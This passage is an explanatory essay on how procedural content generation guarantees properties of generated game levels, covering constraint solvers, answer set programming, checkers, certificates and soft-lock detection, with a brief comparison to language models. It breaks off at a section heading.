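# What procedural content generation research teaches about guaranteeing properties of generated output

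## Generated game content and what it means to guarantee a property of it

Procedural content generation is the use of algorithms to make game content, such as levels, maps and puzzles. *Search-Based Procedural Content Generation* (Togelius, Yannakakis and colleagues, 2011) counts almost everything that affects play as content, including stories, quests, rules and weapons, but excludes the game engine and the behaviour of computer-controlled characters. A typical program expands a small input, such as a random number (a seed) or a few settings, into something much larger. A map editor in which a person places every wall does not qualify, because the software generates nothing itself.

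The technique is about as old as home computing. Don Worth's *Beneath Apple Manor* (1978), for the Apple II, was one of the first games to use it. Michael Toy and Glenn Wichman wrote *Rogue* (1980) as students, partly because they were tired of adventure games that never changed between playthroughs. *Rogue* generated a new dungeon for every game. David Braben and Ian Bell had only a few tens of kilobytes of memory for their space-trading game *Elite* (1984), so the program stored seeds and used them to recompute eight galaxies of 256 planets each.

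Toy and Wichman ran into the subject's central difficulty almost immediately. Their first dungeons were purely random, and sometimes the stairway down was in a room the player couldn't enter. They fixed this by placing rooms on a three-by-three grid and then connecting them with hallways.

In the textbook *Procedural Content Generation in Games*, Shaker, Togelius and Nelson (2016) call a dungeon with no entrance or exit a catastrophic failure, whereas a flower that looks a bit weird does no further harm. Togelius and colleagues distinguish necessary content, which players must get through to progress, from optional content, which they can avoid. Necessary content must always be correct, but optional content may occasionally fail. Many of the random weapons in the shooter *Borderlands* (2009), for example, are useless, and sorting through them is part of the fun. Whether content is necessary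 depends on the game, since a dungeon can be compulsory in one and a detour in another. Failures matter even more when the program generates content during play, because no designer sees the level before the player does.

### Kinds of generator

A generator is any process that produces content, from a hand-written algorithm to a neural network. Its possibility space is the set of all outputs it can produce.

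A constructive generator builds its output in one pass. In *Constructive generation methods for dungeons and levels*, Shaker, Liapis and colleagues add that these methods run in a fixed, usually short time and don't evaluate the result to decide whether to generate another. Any correctness must therefore come from the steps themselves, and one way to ensure it is to use only operations that can never produce broken content. In the grid of rooms in *Rogue*, for example, the stairs cannot be cut off if the hallways connect all the rooms.

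Search-based generation developed from generate-and-test, a simpler method in which a program produces a candidate, tests it and discards it if it fails. In the search-based version, the test grades each candidate instead of passing or failing it, and the program uses the grades to decide what to try next. Most such systems use evolutionary algorithms, which keep a population of candidate levels, rank them and replace the worst with randomly altered copies of the best. The way the program stores a level affects which levels the search can reach. If it stores a maze as a grid of cells, the search can in principle reach every maze of that size, but if it stores a list of desired properties, such as the number of rooms, the search can reach only the mazes that a further procedure builds from such lists. Even the highest-graded level in the population may have no route to its exit unless the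 designer makes the route a condition of acceptance.

In constraint-based generation, the designer writes rules for what a level may contain and what it must never contain, often in answer set programming, a logic language for such statements. A general-purpose program called a constraint solver then searches for an arrangement that breaks none of the rules. Levels that violate a written rule are outside the possibility space, but the solver does not enforce requirements the designer left out. In Tanagra, a system described in the textbook by Shaker and colleagues, a human designer draws part of a two-dimensional platform level and a solver fills in the rest so that the whole level stays playable.

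*Procedural Content Generation via Machine Learning (PCGML)* (2017) defines this approach as generating game content with models trained on existing content. *Increasing Generality in Machine Learning through Procedural Content Generation* (2019) notes that the difficulty, compared with generating images, is that game content has to function. A model trained on finished levels learns which elements usually appear next to each other, but these regularities need not include every condition for successful play, as Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era*. In the survey *Procedural Content Generation in Games*, Farrokhi Maleki and Zhao (2024) reviewed work that generated levels with generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network learns to produce imitations that another cannot tell from real examples. That work treated levels purely as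 images during training and ignored the constraints that make a level valid.

A large generative model is a machine-learned generator on a far bigger scale, a neural network trained on very large data that produces text, code, images or other media by sampling. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, the network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A program draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it, and runs the network again on the longer text, until it draws a marker that ends the output. The probability of a whole output is the product of the steps:

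P(y₁, y₂, …, yₙ) = p(y₁) × p(y₂ | y₁) × … × p(yₙ | y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

where each factor also depends on the user's prompt. Some much older level generators run the same loop. In a Markov chain, as Farrokhi Maleki and Zhao explain, the probability of the next piece depends on the few pieces before it. A language model puts a network in place of the table of probabilities and takes far more of the preceding text into account. Togelius and colleagues class the Markov chain as a constructive method, and by the same reasoning a language model that answers once, with no check on the answer, is a constructive generator too. It lacks what made construction safe in *Rogue*, though, because nothing limits each step to moves that keep the output correct.

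### Specifications, checkers and certificates

A guarantee needs an exact description of its subject. For example, a very small level might have a start room that holds one key, a door A that leads to the exit, and a door B that leads to a closet. The key opens either door, but opening one uses up the key. A program can store the whole level as a few facts: three places, two doors, one key and one rule about the key.

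A specification is a statement of what an output must satisfy, written precisely enough for a machine to check. For example, "at least one sequence of legal moves leads from the start to the exit" is a specification, but "the level should be fun" is too imprecise to be one. A level with such a sequence is solvable, though it may still contain a soft-lock, a state from which the player can no longer finish. A hard constraint is a yes-or-no condition that every accepted output must meet, unlike a score, which a search tries to raise.

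A specification seldom matches exactly what its author wanted, and the difference is the specification gap. Luo and colleagues describe an example in ScriptDoctor, a system that generates small puzzle games with a language model. ScriptDoctor accepts a game only if a search program has found a solution longer than ten moves for every level. This rule screens out trivial puzzles, but also interesting ones that take eight moves.

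A checker is a procedure that accepts or rejects a finished output. It can err by accepting a bad output (a false accept) or rejecting a good one (a false reject). *Learning Local Constraints for Reinforcement-Learned Content Generators* (2026) uses a checker that can make both errors. It tests levels of *Lode Runner*, a game in which the player collects gold, dodges enemies and can dig through the floor. To test quickly whether the player can reach all the gold, the researchers ran a breadth-first search (every position one move away, then every position two moves away, and so on) over simplified rules. These rules leave out digging and moving enemies, and the search ignores dead ends and the order in which the player collects the gold. Only 22.67% of the original *Lode Runner* levels pass. People play the published game to the end, so presumably nearly all of the other 77% are false rejects.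 A level can also be falsely accepted if fetching one piece of gold strands the player away from the next. The researchers call the measure "perceived playability". It may be good enough as a training signal, but it could not support a guarantee that a level is playable.

False rejects waste computing time and reduce the variety of accepted levels, but false accepts defeat the guarantee. The worse the generator is, the larger the share of accepted levels that are broken. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 candidates are good, and the checker passes all the good ones and 5% of the bad. Then 45 bad levels pass along with the 100 good ones, so 31% of the accepted levels are broken. If 900 of the 1,000 candidates were good, only about one in 180 levels accepted by the same checker would be broken.

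A certificate is evidence supplied with an output that makes a property quick to check. For a level, the natural certificate is a playthrough, a list of moves that ends at the exit. Finding a playthrough can take a long search, but replaying it is fast, and a successful replay under the game's real rules proves that the level is solvable. The survey by Luo and colleagues includes a tool for designing three-dimensional obstacle courses that returns playthroughs on request. Designers can add conditions, such as avoiding a region or jumping only twice. In playtests, people solved the resulting obstacles in the ways the designers had intended. Failing to find a playthrough is much weaker evidence, because a search that stops after a minute has not shown that no solution exists.

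### One output or every output

The claim that a generator makes only solvable levels is much stronger than the claim that one level is solvable. S(y) means that output y meets the specification. A successful playthrough proves S(y) for one level, but the claim about the generator requires S(y) to hold for every y in the possibility space, which may contain more levels than anyone could inspect.

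Researchers do study generators as wholes. *Preliminary Poetics of Procedural Generation in Games* discusses Gillian Smith's expressive range analysis, which examines the space of levels a generator can create and its bias towards particular kinds. Analysts usually have to work from a sample, which is fine for finding biases but poor for ruling out rare failures. If 1,000 sampled levels are all solvable, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 0.3% of the generator's levels are unsolvable. A game that generates a million levels could still contain about 3,000 that nobody can finish.

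A simple way to get from the weaker claim to the stronger one is to put a checker with no false accepts behind an unreliable generator and release only what passes. The combination is itself a generator, and everything in its possibility space meets the specification. The drawback is that it can be slow. If a fraction p of the candidates passes, the program needs 1/p attempts on average, and if p is zero it never delivers anything.

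### Five places to put a guarantee

Luo and colleagues list four ways in which the conditions for play can enter generated content. A construction procedure can encode them, a search can check them, a model can learn them imperfectly from examples, or a repair step can enforce them. Learning from examples yields a tendency, which is useful but guarantees nothing. Without it, and with solvers and the game itself counted separately, there are five places where a designer can put a guarantee:

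- in the construction, where every step keeps the output correct;
- in a solver, which returns only arrangements that meet all the written rules;
- in a test afterwards, where a checker examines each finished candidate and the program discards the failures;
- in a repair step, which changes a faulty output as little as possible until it meets the hard constraints;
- in the game's own rules, which can give the player a way past bad content, as when a player drops a useless weapon and picks up another.

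Designers can combine these methods, but none is better than the specification behind it. *High-quality generation of dynamic game content via small language models* (2026) describes a system that tests its output after generation, against a soft specification. A small language model called DefameLM writes propaganda posters of about 150 words for a medieval market place, in which one character attacks another's reputation. Each poster has to use one or two pieces of intelligence, suit a particular audience, stay in period and be funny. The system retries until language models acting as judges pass the poster on every requirement. These requirements have the form of hard constraints with a checker, but no exact procedure decides whether a poster is funny, so the loop guarantees only that the judges passed it.

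### One notation for level generators and generative AI

The case for applying the same vocabulary to large generative models comes from inside the field. Guzdial (2024), in *Human-AI Interaction Generation*, argues that procedural content generation and generative AI are, at the highest level, the same process, and writes both as

Y = G(X)

Here X is the set of all possible inputs, G is the space of all possible generators, and Y is the collection of their possible outputs. Inputs include prompts and the random noise that starts a dungeon generator. For a particular generator g, Y_g is the possibility space, and X_g is the set of inputs from which g produces a valid output. Guzdial gives ChatGPT as an example, with a possibility space of every combination of strings up to its maximum output length.

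Taken literally, that example rules out any interesting guarantee about the bare model, because a set that contains every string includes every wrong answer and every program that crashes, however improbable training has made them. A guarantee over all outputs has to come from changing g, which the notation allows because a generator need not be a single model. Guzdial mentions that ChatGPT calls outside services such as WolframAlpha as part of its generation process. By the same reasoning, a model whose outputs pass through a checker is one generator with a smaller possibility space.

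Guzdial uses the comparison differently, to identify three attributes that are less present in generative AI tools than in research on procedural generation. Human-centered input alignment is how well a generator's inputs match what people expect to give it. Anhinga, a puzzle-design tool, ran its generator after every edit, and designers significantly preferred a version without it. Adaptability is how much a generator adjusts to its user over a series of exchanges. In Morai Maker, a level editor for *Super Mario Bros.* in which a person and a program take turns, users noticed and preferred a partner that learned from them. Novelty is how far a generator can go beyond the distribution it learned or its author wrote. For example, players ranked games recombined from the learned rules of three older games as more surprising than games by expert developers and equally creative.

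The three do not include output guarantees. Guzdial contrasts input alignment with the usual sense of alignment, which concerns a generator's output, and says the set is probably not exhaustive. Shaker and colleagues had already listed reliability as a desirable property, meaning that a generator can guarantee that its content satisfies given criteria. They warned that designers usually have to trade some reliability against diversity.

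## Level generators built on constraint solvers

With a constraint solver, a designer can guarantee a property of every generated level without writing the procedure that builds the levels. Much of the research on such generators uses answer set programming (ASP). In *Answer Set Programming for Procedural Content Generation* (2011), Smith and Mateas proposed ASP as a general method for making game content.

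### Writing a level as a logic program

An ASP program consists of facts and three kinds of rule. Choice rules state what may vary, such as where the key is. Deductive rules state what follows from the choices, such as which places the player can reach. Integrity constraints state what must never be true of a finished level.

In the notation, ":-" means "if", and a capitalized word stands for any value that fits. Braces enclose a set of options, and the numbers on either side give the minimum and maximum number of options that may be true. A line that starts with ":-" is an integrity constraint.

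The program below describes the small level with one key and two doors, but does not specify where the key is or where each door leads.

```
% FACTS: what exists
place(start; exit; closet).
door(a; b).                        % both doors are in the start room

% CHOICE RULES: what may vary
1 { key_in(P) : place(P) } 1.      % the key lies in exactly one place
1 { leads(D,P) : place(P), P != start } 1 :- door(D).
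                                   % each door leads to one other place
{ open(D) : door(D) } 1 :- has_key.
                                   % the key opens at most one door

% DEDUCTIVE RULES: what follows
reached(start).                    % the player begins here
has_key    :- key_in(P), reached(P).
reached(P) :- leads(D,P), open(D).

% INTEGRITY CONSTRAINTS: what is forbidden
:- leads(a,P), leads(b,P).         % two doors to the same place
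:- not reached(exit).              % a level nobody can finish
```

A solution to such a program is called an answer set. Without the two constraints, this program has 20 answer sets. Forbidding two doors from leading to the same place leaves 10, and also requiring the player to reach the exit leaves two: the original level and its mirror image, with the exit behind door B. The rule about opening doors describes the player's move, so each answer set contains both a level and the door to open, which makes it a certificate that the level can be solved. In *ASP with applications to mazes and levels*, Nelson and Smith recommend generating a reference solution along with the level as the general strategy.

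ASP also treats a fact as true only if its rules support that fact without circular reasoning. Suppose the key to door A is at the exit, and the exit is behind door A. The player needs the key to open the door, but must open the door to reach the key. ASP rejects the circular argument that she has the key because she reached the exit, and reached the exit because she had the key. Ordinary logic allows such arguments, so a solver for ordinary logic could return this level as solvable unless the designer explicitly ruled out circular support.

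Nelson and Smith build a larger example in the same way, a dungeon on a 10-by-10 grid where the player has to find a gem, carry it to an altar and leave by the far corner. One choice rule scatters walls, the gem and the altar over the grid. Five style constraints then make the result look like a dungeon, for instance by requiring walls to fill at least half the map. The resulting maps look reasonable up close but often have no path from the gem to the altar. About a dozen more lines describe a player who moves between neighbouring tiles and passes through three states (before the gem, carrying it, and after the altar). A constraint then rejects every map where the player can't complete the journey, so all the remaining maps are playable.

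### How the solver searches

The solver first removes the variables by replacing each rule with one copy for every combination of values that could matter, a step called grounding. The rule `reached(P) :- leads(D,P), open(D)` becomes four copies here, because there are two doors and each could lead to two places. The number of copies can grow much faster than the size of the level.

The solver then makes one decision at a time and works out its consequences before making the next. Suppose it first puts the key in the closet. The closet is behind a door, and the player needs the key to open any door, so the player can never reach the key or the exit. The solver can reject this placement before deciding where either door leads. It then backtracks, undoing the decision and trying another.

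Many solvers also record the reason for a dead end as a new constraint, called a nogood. In this case the nogood is that the key is not in the closet. In a bigger level it might rule out a combination of a few walls, and the solver would then avoid that combination for the rest of the search, whatever the other tiles were.

Blind generate-and-test has no access to such reasons. It finishes each candidate before testing it, and the test returns only a verdict or a score. Smith and Mateas give the example of a maze whose start is completely walled in. After placing those few walls, a solver can reject every maze that contains them. A generate-and-test program would have to complete each of those mazes before rejecting it.

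Smith and Mateas note that a solver isn't always faster. Its other advantage is that its search is complete, so if it finishes without finding a level, none meets the constraints. Random sampling can't establish this, because a level it fails to find may only be rare. Smith and Mateas used a solver to study chromatic mazes, grids of coloured tiles in which the player may step only to a tile of the same colour or a neighbouring one on a colour wheel. They required longer and longer shortest routes until the solver showed that no such maze existed, which proved an upper limit on the length.

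### Three Refraction tools, each built twice

In *A Case Study of Expressively Constrainable Level Design Automation Tools* (2012), Smith, Andersen and colleagues tried the approach on Refraction, an online puzzle game that teaches fractions and had over 490,000 plays on one website by March 2012. The player arranges pieces on a 10-by-10 grid to carry laser beams to spaceships, each of which needs a particular fraction of full power. Benders turn a beam, splitters divide it into halves or thirds, and combiners add beams whose fractions have the same denominator. Expanders give unlike fractions a common denominator, for example by turning 1/2 into 3/6.

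The researchers wanted puzzles that matched a player's progress, so each puzzle had to be solvable and require particular mathematical skills. They divided the work into three tasks. Mission generation takes a list of sums, such as 1/2 + 1/4, and produces an abstract plan of a solution that specifies which pieces it uses and how the beams connect them. Grid embedding gives every piece a position and a direction so that the plan works on the grid. Puzzle solving takes a finished puzzle and finds a solution or reports that there is none.

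The team first built all three tools in Java. The mission generator was constructive, a pipeline of seven steps that turned the sums into fragments of a plan, joined them, and then added targets, expanders, benders, decoy pieces and obstacles. The other two tools used depth-first search, which places pieces one by one along the beams and backs up when it gets stuck. The team later rebuilt each tool in ASP, using the scripting language Lua for arithmetic on fractions. The ASP embedder guesses positions and directions, deduces which beams connect, and forbids overlapping pieces and missing connections, but it contains no search procedure.

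| Task | Java version | ASP version |
|---|---|---|
| Mission generation | 1,145 lines; under 1 ms | 194 lines of ASP and 38 of Lua; under 1 ms of search, 530 ms of preparation |
| Grid embedding | 987 lines; 650 ms | 75 lines of ASP; 110 ms of search, 630 ms of preparation |
| Puzzle solving | 988 lines; no solution within an hour | 83 lines of ASP and 61 of Lua; 350 ms of search, 340 ms of preparation |

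The times are averages over 1,000 runs on a 2006-era processor, with inputs taken from one complex late-game puzzle. Preparation is mostly grounding. The Java pipeline generated missions much faster than ASP did. The two embedders took about the same total time, although a program can reuse the grounding while its inputs stay the same. Puzzle solving was the only task for which the tool was usable with ASP and useless without it.

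The comparison is not a clean test of the two approaches. The team wrote the ASP versions second, when they understood the problems better, and the line counts leave out the solver, which other people had spent years improving. Search technique also mattered a great deal, since the Java embedder became up to 10,000 times faster on realistic problems after the team copied the ASP version's technique of restarting the search at growing intervals. The fairest reading of the table is probably that a designer who uses an off-the-shelf solver gets such techniques without having to know about them.

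ASP also made the tools easier to combine. Some missions cannot fit on any grid, so the team had been generating missions until one fit. With both tools in ASP, they could paste the two programs together and have the solver search for a mission and its layout at the same time.

Smith and colleagues did not count how many of their puzzles were solvable, because they considered all six tools correct by design. Their reasoning is logically sound, but it depends heavily on the encoding being accurate. An ASP generator contains its own description of the game's rules, separate from the game's code. If the two disagree, the generator can produce a puzzle that nobody can finish in the real game. Replaying a puzzle's reference solution in the game would catch that error for that puzzle.

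### Levels that meet every constraint and are still wrong

When Smith and colleagues ran the ASP embedder's solver with a fast, simple search strategy, it often packed all the pieces into a cluster near one corner of the grid. Nobody wanted these layouts, though they satisfied the problem definition exactly. The team tried adding randomness and switching to other strategies, but neither reliably prevented the clustering.

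They succeeded once they wrote down what they meant by balance. The revised program required a beam to pass through at least one piece in each of the northern, southern, eastern and western halves of the grid. They then treated other matters of taste in the same way, such as whether beams crossed and whether pieces sat so close together that the beam between them couldn't be seen.

This is a simple example of the specification gap. The designers' idea of a good puzzle included its composition, but their constraints covered only the rules of the game. Search details unrelated to the game determined which permitted layout turned up first. The written rule for balance is also only an approximation, because a layout could use all four halves of the grid and still look bad.

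The older tools also had a specification gap, but it was harder to see. One step of the Java mission generator added a target for every loose beam, so its planned solutions never wasted laser power. This was a side effect of the procedure that nobody had listed as a requirement, and the team made it an explicit option in the ASP version. With a solver, somebody has to notice and write down requirements that a hand-written generator can meet by accident.

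Nelson and Smith's dungeons had a similar problem even after every map was playable. In many of them, taking the gem to the altar was only a small detour on the way to the exit, so the quest hardly mattered. Nelson and Smith needed a condition on every possible way of playing the map, which requires a harder kind of search. If they had only required a longer route in the reference solution, players could still have taken the short one.

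In Smith and Mateas's view, the normal way to design a generator is to start with loose rules, look at some results, write a constraint against whatever is wrong with them, and repeat. Variations Forever, their generator of rules for small arcade games, once produced a game in which the goal was to escape but a wall enclosed the whole playing area. A few lines describing that pattern were enough to exclude it.

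Some properties are hard to describe exactly. Smith and Mateas consider it infeasible to capture the difficulty of a maze, for example, but simple to list several ways in which a maze is too easy. They suggest forbidding these recognisable failures. This brings the constraints closer to the intended property, but it excludes only failures that somebody has already seen or imagined.

### Tanagra and constraints during design

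When nobody can write down some of a level's requirements, a designer can keep working on the level while the solver handles the rest. Tanagra, by Gillian Smith, Whitehead and Mateas (2011), supports this approach in platform games, in which the player runs and jumps between platforms. The designer can keep moving pieces of the level and can ask for many different levels that fit the same partial design.

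Tanagra divides level generation between a planning language, ABL, and a numerical constraint solver, Choco. According to the earlier demonstration paper on *Tanagra*, ABL expresses patterns of level geometry, such as a jump over a gap, and responds to the designer's changes in real time. Choco then places the geometry exactly, so that the player can reach every platform. Smith and Mateas describe the arrangement as a solver inside a larger generate-and-test process, which suits requirements that can't be expressed in the solver's language.

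This division of labour is sensible because people easily get the arithmetic of a jump wrong when they move a platform late in the design, but a designer can see whether the jump is interesting. Checking the level during design also shows the designer the consequences of each change immediately, so broken levels are caught early. But the method needs a person, so it cannot supply the taste missing from a game that makes its levels during play. Smith and colleagues also noted in 2012 that it remained to be seen whether Tanagra would be applicable to a deployed game.

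### Sturgeon and learned patterns

Writing down what makes a level look right is slow, and example levels already contain much of that information. Sturgeon (Cooper, 2022) takes its local patterns from example levels and its other requirements from a designer. Cooper used it to generate levels for seven games, including *Super Mario Bros.* and *The Legend of Zelda*, usually taking the patterns from a single level of each game.

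Sturgeon gives every cell of the grid one true-or-false variable for each kind of tile and requires exactly one of them to be true. It then limits neighbouring tiles to combinations found in an example level, so the top of a pipe can appear only beside tiles that it neighbours in the example. The generator WaveFunctionCollapse copies local patterns in a similar way. A soft constraint favours levels that use each tile about as often as the example does. The last constraints require a path from the start to the goal.

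Sturgeon represents each cell as a point and each possible move as an arrow between points that exists only under certain conditions. A jump, for instance, needs solid ground under its starting cell and empty cells along its arc. No arrow on the path leads into the start or out of the goal. Every cell has at most one arrow in and one arrow out, and every cell on the path except the start needs an arrow in. Following the arrows back from the goal must therefore lead to the start, because the grid is finite and no cell can come up twice. Separate closed loops of arrows can appear elsewhere in the level. ASP forbids such circular arguments, but they are harmless here because they cannot touch the path. Sturgeon can therefore use ordinary logic solvers as well as an ASP solver, or run two at once and use the result from whichever finishes first.

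The guarantee applies to a simplified model of each game. For example, the movement rules for *Super Cat Tales* leave out speed and the differences between the cats. Some levels also contained unfinished pyramids or windows that weren't round, because the learned patterns can be correct in each small neighbourhood without forming a whole object.

Cooper also used the solver to find out which levels were possible. He tried to generate a *Super Mario Bros.* level for each of 36 combinations of the number of gaps and the number of solid tiles, allowing ten minutes for each. The solver found 19 levels, ran out of time on seven combinations, and presumably proved the other ten impossible. A solver can prove a level impossible only if its search finishes, and the time-outs show that in practice it may not.

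When the player has to pick up keys or push boxes, a path from start to goal doesn't prove that the level can be completed, because those actions change the level. *Sturgeon-MKIII* (Cooper, 2023) therefore represents a game's mechanics as rules for replacing tiles. If `@` is the player and `-` is an empty cell, a rule that turns `@ -` into `- @` moves the player one step to the right. If `%` is a key and `&` is a player holding one, a rule that turns `@ %` into `- &` picks up the key. The solver fills in a series of grids at once. Each grid must follow from the one before by permitted replacements, and the player must have completed the level in the last grid, so the series proves that the level can be completed.

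Constraint solvers can also generate unsolvable levels on purpose. *Analysis of Robustness of a Large Game Corpus* (2025) did this by adding a constraint that the goal must be unreachable.

In *Sturgeon-MKIV*, Cooper and Bazzaz extended the method from grids to graphs, which are networks of labelled points and connections. A person still writes the rules of play by hand in these systems, as *Representing and Generating Levels Over Time through Playtrace Reconstructive Partitioning* (2026) notes of Sturgeon-MKIII. In *Spacetime Level Generation and Editing with Constraints from Examples*, Vandara, Facey and Cooper treat a level and its solution as one block, with time as a third dimension, and learn the constraints on the block from examples. This saves work but weakens the guarantee, because the generated levels are solvable under the rules the software inferred, which may differ from the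 game's actual rules.

### Horswill's criticism of answer set programming

All these guarantees depend on people writing correct rules, so it matters how easily they can find a mistake. Horswill (2021) argues in *Answer Set Programming for PCG* that ASP makes this needlessly hard. In ordinary logic, adding a statement can only remove solutions. If a level that should be possible never appears, at least one statement must contradict it, and the designer can look for that statement. In ASP, adding a rule can remove solutions, add them, or do both.

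The key-and-door program shows why. If its author forgets the line that lets the player open a door, the program has no solutions, even though every remaining line is correct and none rules out the missing levels. The solver counts a statement as false unless a rule supports it, so without that line it treats every door as closed. Putting the line back adds solutions. Horswill recalls spending 20 minutes with three doctoral students, one of whom was writing a thesis on ASP, over a 12-line program that had no solutions. They managed to write other programs that did the job but never found out what was wrong with that one.

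Horswill proposes using answer set programming (ASP) only where it is needed. Many generation tasks, such as choosing compatible personality traits for a character, involve no chains of cause and effect, so ordinary logic solvers can handle them. His own CatSAT takes this approach and is used in a commercial game. Reachability is harder because ordinary first-order logic cannot, in general, express "connected by some number of steps". Horswill would like an ordinary logic solver that also lets designers declare that a relation holds exactly between places connected by repeated steps. Another option is an ordinary solver with a built-in procedure for checking connections in a graph. He accepts that some tasks still seem to need ASP, including generating whole games and generating levels that force the player to use a particular method.

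Nelson's web version of the textbook examples, *ASP level generation examples from our PCG textbook*, is more favourable, noting that a designer can add requirements to an ASP program by appending lines, without editing the old ones. The two views are compatible, because an integrity constraint in ASP can only remove solutions. The surprises come from new choice rules and deductive rules. A new deductive rule can let in levels that the program used to exclude, which is more dangerous for guarantees than removing levels. For example, an author who adds a magic door and forgets that it can also lead into a sealed room has weakened a requirement without changing the code for it.

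### Limits of scale

The time these solvers need can grow exponentially with the size of the level. Smith and Mateas report that the worst cases are uncommon, and that realistic content problems usually have so many solutions that finding one is easy. Their solver took 250 milliseconds to find and draw a 6-by-6 chromatic maze with a solution of 20 to 35 steps, and about a second to generate 10,000 mazes. But when they asked for the longest possible solution on a 21-by-21 grid, the best maze after two hours needed 114 steps. Another researcher's evolutionary search had found one that needed 292, in an unknown amount of time.

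How hard a level is to generate depends on what the designer asks for as well as on the level's size. Nelson's page includes a maze program that prefers horizontal corridors. It works on a 5-by-5 grid but becomes too slow to be practical on much larger ones, although Nelson says the encoding could be more efficient. Cooper (2022) found that Sturgeon could make a small *Super Mario Bros.* level in two or three seconds, but needed a median of 10.5 minutes to repair one with as few changes as possible. *Level Generation with Constrained Expressive Range* (2025) compared pattern templates and found that the choice of template affected how often the generator produced a level within a fixed time.

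Generating a playthrough along with a level makes the constraint problem much larger. A 15-by-15 grid with three kinds of tile needs 675 variables, but a playthrough represented as a series of 40 such grids needs 27,000. Cooper and Bazzaz (2025) measured the effect in *A Constraint-Based Graph Grammar Approach Unifying Level and Playthrough Generation*, using plans for adventure-game levels with keys, locks and quest items. Generating a plan of about 26 points took a median of six seconds. When the solver also had to place the items and produce a playthrough, the median rose to 585 seconds and the slowest run took 1,626. They concluded that times this long might rule out generation during play.

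Designers can speed up the search by restricting it. Cooper and Bazzaz let the person writing a rule specify which points it may connect, which cut the time from 18.6 seconds to 1.8 in a small test. Writing these hints takes extra effort, and a careless one could exclude good levels.

A generator can also solve a coarse version of the level first. Anthony Smith and Bryson, in *A Logical Approach to Building Dungeons*, wanted dungeons of 60 by 60 tiles, which they judged far too large to solve tile by tile. They divided the map into 36 regions and had the solver choose a type of room or corridor for each, ensuring that neighbouring regions joined up and that the player could get from the start to the end. The solver took about six seconds to produce one layout and hardly longer to produce 100. A simpler program could then draw the tiles. The guarantee carries over to the finished map only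 if every drawn room has the openings its type requires. Smith and Bryson left assessing playability for later work.

### Evidence from built systems

A working generator shows that a guarantee is feasible for one kind of content at one size. The Refraction tools provided guarantees for a popular game not designed for generation, though on a small grid with only a handful of movable pieces. Tanagra provided them fast enough to keep up with a designer's edits, and Sturgeon provided them for several games with one set of methods. These systems don't show how long the same approach would take on a larger level or with more complicated rules.

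Building a working generator also doesn't show that its constraints were the right ones. Every level it produces meets them, so checking more levels against them reveals nothing new. The evidence has to come from people who look at the levels or play them. The Refraction study examined code, running times and visual style, but not how players fared with the generated puzzles. The puzzles were meant to make players practise particular operations on fractions, but the generators guaranteed only that some solution used those operations, so a player might find another solution that avoided them.

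## Formal results on solvable levels, dead ends and shortcuts

A designer who says a level "works" can mean at least three things. The level may be solvable. It may be free of soft-locks, so the player can still reach the exit from every state she can get into. Or it may be free of shortcuts, so every solution uses what the designer meant the level to require.

### The states of the key-and-doors level

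In the small level described earlier, a key in the start room opens either door A, which leads to the exit, or door B, which leads to a closet. Opening a door uses up the key. A state records everything that can change during play, and this level has six states that the player can reach:

1. in the start room, with the key on the floor;
2. in the start room, holding the key;
3. in the start room, with door A open and the key gone;
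4. at the exit, with the level complete;
5. in the start room, with door B open and the key gone;
6. in the closet, with door B open and the key gone.

The player moves from state 1 to state 2 by picking up the key, and then to state 3 or state 5 by opening a door. The route 1, 2, 3, 4 proves that the level is solvable. But a player who opens door B can only walk back and forth between states 5 and 6, so both are soft-locks.

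A second key in the closet removes the dead ends. The player can now fetch that key, return and open door A. The six old states remain, and five are added. In two of them the player holds the second key, either in the closet or in the start room. In the other three both doors are open, and she is in the start room, in the closet or at the exit. She can reach the exit from all eleven states. She can't waste the second key, because door B is already open by the time she finds it.

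Suppose the designer added the closet to teach players that one door can hide the key to another. The level still has a shortcut, since a player can open door A with the first key and leave. If the first key fits only door B and the second fits only door A, every solution goes through the closet, and the level is solvable with no dead ends or shortcuts.

A level without soft-locks is always solvable, because the states from which the player must be able to reach the exit include the starting state. Ruling out shortcuts doesn't guarantee solvability, since a level that nobody can finish has no solutions to count as shortcuts, so a designer has to require solvability separately.

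### Soft-locks in temporal logic

Computation tree logic is a language for statements about branching futures. As Gunter (2026) explains, A means "on all paths forward" and E means "on some path". Three more letters describe what happens along a path: G means "at every state", F means "at some state", and U means "until". In the version with two keys, the three properties are:

- solvable: EF exit
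- free of soft-locks: AG EF exit
- free of shortcuts: ¬E(¬closet U exit)

The middle formula means that wherever the player goes, she can still reach the exit. The last one means that she can't reach the exit without first entering the closet.

A program can find soft-locks with two searches. One starts at the beginning of the level and lists every state the player can reach. The other works backwards from the exit and lists every state from which the player can reach it. Any state on the first list but not the second is a soft-lock. In the level with one key, the backward search finds states 4, 3, 2 and 1, so states 5 and 6 are soft-locks.

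Mawhorter and Smith (2021), in *Softlock Detection for Super Metroid with Computation Tree Logic*, applied computation tree logic to a game in which the player builds up speed and collects items that give new abilities. They modelled part of the original game on a grid of tiles, then made plausible changes to its design. They found soft-locks that were far from obvious and turned the check's counterexamples into pictures that explained the problem. The method needs a model of the game compact enough for a computer to list its states.

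### Generating levels without soft-locks

Cooper and Bazzaz (2025), in *Stuck in the Middle*, built a forward search from the start and a backward search from the goal into the constraint-based generator Sturgeon, so that the solver avoids soft-locks while choosing the tiles. They gave each search a fixed number of layers. The first layer of the forward search contains only the start, and each later layer adds the cells one move further away. The backward search does the same from the goal. The last two layers of each search must be identical, which shows that the search has found every cell it can. The player must also be able to get to the goal from every cell she can reach.

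Without an exception for pits, the solver would have generated none, because a player who falls into one can't reach the goal. She isn't stuck, though, since she has lost and will start again. Cooper and Bazzaz therefore also track "sinks", the cells from which the player will inevitably lose. Their condition, AG (EF exit ∨ AF lost), where ∨ means "or", is slightly weaker than AG EF exit.

They generated 50 levels for each of three games and compared the generation times with those of Sturgeon's older method, which guarantees only that a path to the goal exists. The median time rose from 0.17 to 0.53 seconds in a digging game, from 0.18 to 1.38 in a game of sliding on ice, and from 1.59 to 7.36 in a version of *Super Mario Bros.* The fixed number of layers also excludes any level that needs a longer search, which reduces variety somewhat but cannot allow a soft-lock.

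The method covers only movement, so a state is just a cell on the map. Keys and power-ups would multiply the number of states, because the same cell can be safe with a key and a dead end without one. A map of 100 cells with 20 doors, each open or closed, could have more than 100 million states.

### Ruling out every shortcut

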